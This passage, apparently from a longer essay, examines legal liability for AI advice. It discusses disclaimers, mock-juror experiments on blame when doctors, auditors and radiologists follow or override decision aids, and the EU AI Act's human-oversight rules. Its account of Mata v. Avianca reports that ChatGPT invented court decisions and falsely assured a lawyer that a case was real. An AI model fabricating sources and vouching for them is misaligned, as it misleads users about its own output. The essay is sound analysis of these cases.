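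The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes purely financial loss, as well as damage to the product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for professional purposes. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give a right to compensation. Only individuals can claim. A patient injured by a chatbot's advice might therefore have a claim, but a traveler in Moffatt's position or a company in Nippon Life's would have to use another law.

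### Fair notice or a transfer of risk

Defenders of disclaimers argue that a vendor cannot see a patient's medical history or a tenant's lease, and cannot eliminate every error from a system that relies on educated guesses. Levy and Bell similarly argued that developers of medical software can no more guarantee a good result than a doctor can. Defenders also say that a clear notice lets adults decide whether imperfect advice is worth having, and lets the vendor charge less because the price does not have to cover every user's losses. OpenAI's lawyers add that ChatGPT helps people who have to represent themselves in court.

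Critics of disclaimers argue that they shift losses to people who cannot foresee the errors. Supporters of strict liability in the 1980s argued that a vendor is in the best position to prevent defects and can spread the cost of the rest through insurance or prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives a million answers about medicines and one in 10,000 causes a user a $5,000 loss, so that 100 people lose a total of $500,000. A liable vendor can cover the losses by charging 50 cents per answer, but if a disclaimer protects the vendor, each of the 100 people bears the full $5,000.

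Preventing errors is a better argument for vendor liability than spreading their cost. Suppose $100,000 of extra testing would halve the errors and save users $250,000. A vendor that has to cover users' losses would gain $150,000 by testing. A vendor with an effective disclaimer would gain nothing unless users could see that the product had improved and would pay more for it. In Erlei and colleagues' experimental market, people often could not identify good systems without reliable information.

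Liability can also do harm by shutting down useful services. If each of the million answers is worth an average of $1 to its user, the service provides twice as much benefit as harm, but a company that offers it free might close it rather than pay $500,000. People who cannot afford a doctor or lawyer would lose the most. How often this would happen is an empirical question that appeals to fairness cannot settle.

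Whether a disclaimer gives fair notice also depends on whether people can act on it. A patient can learn from "Do not use this to change the dose of epilepsy medication; call your doctor" which decision to take to a doctor, but has to work that out alone after reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes." General warnings like the second have had small and inconsistent effects on behavior. Asay and Hales found that a disclaimer hardly changed investors' valuations but left them feeling less entitled to compensation afterwards. A disclaimer with those effects protects the vendor more than the user.

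Levy and Bell also advised vendors to consider building systems that only recommend an action and leave the decision to a person, because a court is then less likely to blame the software. This design may prevent harm as well as reduce the vendor's liability when the person deciding is a doctor who can examine the patient, but when patients must decide for themselves and cannot judge the recommendation, it mainly shifts the loss from the vendor to them.

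## Who is blamed for following or overriding the system

When a system only recommends and a doctor decides, an injured patient can sue the doctor as well as the vendor. Lawyers for the doctor and the patient will then compare the doctor's decision with the system's advice. A doctor who expects this may follow advice they think is wrong.

Suppose that a doctor and a system disagree about a diagnosis, that one of them is right, and that the doctor is 60% sure of their own answer. A mistake costs the doctor 100 units of blame after overriding the system but only 60 after following it. These costs are invented. The expected blame is:

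overriding = 0.4 × 100 = 40

following = 0.6 × 60 = 36

Following the advice is safer for the doctor, although it gives the patient the wrong diagnosis 60% of the time, compared with 40% when the doctor overrides it. Under these penalties, the doctor is better off following any advice that has more than a 37.5% chance of being right.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) suggests why people might be blamed more for wrongly overriding an algorithm than for wrongly following it. A manager whose hire performs badly can explain the decision more easily if every indicator was positive than if an algorithm advised against it. People may also forgive a cautious decision that overrides risky advice more readily than a risky decision that overrides cautious advice. A doctor who orders an extra scan after the system reports nothing wrong has less to fear than one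 who cancels a scan the system recommended.

### Auditors in front of judges and jurors

Accounting researchers tested these ideas long before chatbots. Auditors examine a company's accounts, and investors may sue them for missing a serious misstatement. In *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) explained that some audit firms adopted decision aids partly to create a standard they could defend in court. But a court might then use that standard against an auditor who departed from it.

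Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, asked American judges to assess a case of alleged audit failure. The judges considered auditors more liable if they had used an aid incompletely than if they had used none. If auditors had used the aid fully and missed the misstatement because the aid failed to detect it, the judges considered them no less liable than auditors without an aid.

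Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked actual jurors to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against an auditor, and varied how reliable a decision aid was and what the auditor did with it. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible for the failure than one who used no aid. They held an auditor who followed it less responsible than one who used no aid, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to the auditor's liability.

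The jurors' reasoning is partly sound, because overriding a very reliable aid is usually a mistake. But a jury sees only the overrides that ended badly, so an auditor who overrules an aid ten times and is right nine times will be judged in court on the one error.

Jurors may not always consider an aid's reliability. In a similar experiment by Rufus, 226 jurors considered a lawsuit against a tax adviser. They held the adviser less liable for following an aid and more liable for overriding it, whether or not the aid was reliable.

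Jurors can also blame professionals for handing work to a machine. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied audits in which software flags many unusual transactions and someone must choose which ones to investigate. Jurors saw more negligence when AI made that choice than when members of the audit team did. This study compared AI with human colleagues, whereas Lowe and colleagues compared auditors who followed an aid with auditors who had none or overrode it. It would be consistent for jurors to prefer that a human choose and still blame an auditor for rejecting a good aid's advice.

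### Whether fear of a lawsuit changes what professionals do

Blame can affect reliance only if professionals anticipate it. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, tested 118 audit practitioners and found that they relied more on an aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high, and also when the client's financial controls were weak.

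The aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic. According to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, an account of the same experiment, auditors seemed to defer to it when both risks were high. Those who relied on it most had little confidence in their final decisions but believed that using the aid would help them defend those decisions in court. This is better evidence than high reliance alone that auditors deferred to protect themselves, because those who simply trusted the aid should have felt more confident. It also fits the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment tools they did not consider especially reliable.

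*Computer Says No* (2021) argues that accountability can instead reduce automation bias, because people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information. The two findings are compatible if people prepare for the kind of judgment they expect. Auditors have a reason to examine the evidence if they will have to explain it, but if they expect a court to ask only whether they followed the firm's aid, they have a reason to follow it.

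### Doctors who accept or reject advice

Early medical experiments found a smaller penalty for overriding an aid. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge doctors whose patients had come to harm. Participants blamed a doctor who had followed an aid against the doctor's own opinion less than one who had used no aid. A doctor who had defied the aid seemed about as much at fault as one who had used none.

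*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008) used a more realistic test, in which people eligible for jury service were mailed a DVD of a malpractice trial over suspected appendicitis. Whether the doctor had used an aid did not affect how often jurors found that the doctor had failed to meet the standard of care. But jurors who found against the doctor punished the doctor more harshly for defying the aid than for following it.

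*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), the researchers' earlier summary of the trial, also reported that jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who ignored an aid when the symptoms pointed to appendicitis. Both versions agree about punishment, so the evidence for harsher punishment is firmer than the evidence for more adverse verdicts.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020 to read about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

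Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries decide between experts hired by the two sides. The table groups the ratings by the treatment the patient received.

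| Average rating (higher means more reasonable) | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Nonstandard dose, AI for it | Nonstandard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

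In 2020, participants rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had advised against it, and the difference was the same for the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the rating by 0.68 points. The AI's support for a treatment therefore affected their ratings more than whether other doctors normally gave it. Some legal scholars had predicted the reverse, that the law's preference for standard care would make doctors afraid to follow unusual AI advice.

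Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four ratings fall in the same order as in the earlier study. But the AI's support was worth only 0.42 points, about two thirds less than before. The two studies recruited from different panels, so the drop may not mean that Americans have become less impressed by AI, but the smaller effect gives doctors much less reason to defer to it. In Germany, the AI's support clearly mattered to physicians only for the nonstandard dose, and to the public only for the standard one.

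Almost all of these averages are also above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to accept the doctor's decision even when it went against the AI. Every patient in the scenarios was harmed, so the ratings don't capture the main way a good override protects a doctor, which is by preventing harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is extremely confident that the advice will hurt the patient should reject it, since an unharmed patient has nothing to sue over.

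### Radiologists, and what error rates do to a verdict

Rating how reasonable an action was is different from reaching a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

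| What jurors learned about AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | One third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, missing a bleed. The share of jurors who sided with the patient rose by almost 20 percentage points when the AI had found the bleed, but fell by only about six when the AI had missed it too.

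When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors the system's error rate reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, thinks people otherwise assume AI gets everything right, and says that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. Another possible explanation, for the radiologist who agreed with the AI, is that once jurors learn a system rarely misses anything, a bleed it missed may seem very hard to see.

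The share of a system's alarms that are false is useful in judging a radiologist who overrode one. If half are false, dismissing an alarm is an ordinary part of the job. A jury that does not know this may see only that a computer found a bleed and the radiologist ignored it.

The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors and the same missed bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Forming an opinion first may help professionals judge advice, and here it also made rejecting the alarm easier to defend. But a second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026)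 notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says that the consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to. Patients then have unnecessary follow-up scans, which bring anxiety and expense. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that when doctors cannot inspect a system's reasoning, liability encourages them to always comply with it, however accurate it is. The experiments do not show an incentive that strong. In the brain bleed case, half of the jurors still sided against a radiologist whose reading matched the AI's.

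A professional who followed bad advice might also hope that jurors will blame the system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans scenarios such as a harmful weight-loss plan and asked them to divide the fault. About a third assigned some of it to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the system's user rather than only to the company that deployed it. None of the users in these scenarios was a doctor following advice, but the result suggests that jurors who first blame the system may shift some of that blame to the professional once they learn that an AI cannot be at fault.

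### The duty to verify

Following a system's advice can be negligent. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on AI without thinking critically about the diagnosis could be grounds for a malpractice claim. One also worried about having to record each time they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, because a patient's lawyer could later use the record.

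Courts have held lawyers responsible for relying on a chatbot's mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The lawyers made things worse by standing by the decisions after the airline and the court questioned them. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have since sanctioned lawyers over invented citations, treating them as a professional failure to verify sources.

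The lawyers' position differs from that of the auditors whom jurors excused for following a reliable aid, largely because the lawyers' errors were easier to find. Anyone can look up a citation in a legal database within minutes, and the search will almost certainly show whether the case exists. An auditor or a radiologist has no database that contains the right answer. A duty to verify makes most sense where a check is quick and reliable, as it is for invented citations. It is harder to catch a chatbot's wrong summary of a real decision, because the lawyer has to read and understand the decision.

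The penalties also reverse the incentive in the earlier example. Following a chatbot doesn't protect a lawyer from blame, and nobody will blame a lawyer for leaving out a case that doesn't exist. If lawyers still file invented cases, fear of blame cannot be the reason. More likely, they file them because checking takes effort and the answer looks right.

### Awareness as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also allow overseers to remain aware of their own possible automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organization that uses the system, called the deployer in the Act, must assign oversight to people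 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's division of responsibility between providers and deployers does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a provider can add a notice to the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. The paper also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias means knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided. A single wrong decision is weak evidence of bias, since sensible deference also leads to mistakes. The paper recommends that the technical standards developed under the Act refer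 to current research on automation bias.

That research gives little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, and in the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, wrong advice misled people who knew that AI makes errors. Under Article 14, overseers should also be aware of their own tendency to follow the system. This awareness might work better, but it gives them no more information about which answers to doubt. Training in which overseers see the system fail is more promising, because students in Manzey and colleagues' simulation became more careful after a failure than after a spoken warning.

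Knowing about automation bias doesn't change a radiologist's incentives, because juries still judge a missed bleed more harshly if the AI found it. Training could even leave a radiologist who followed bad advice in a worse position, because the hospital could point out that it had warned staff about this mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

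Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to override a system could do more, but only if they can do so without undue risk of blame. At the child-maltreatment hotline, staff overrode wrong risk scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, and they had correct records to support their decisions. An employer could make overrides safer for staff by having them record their own judgment before they see the advice, and by keeping figures on the system's false alarms that a court could consider. Both measures would also help a court recognize a careless override.
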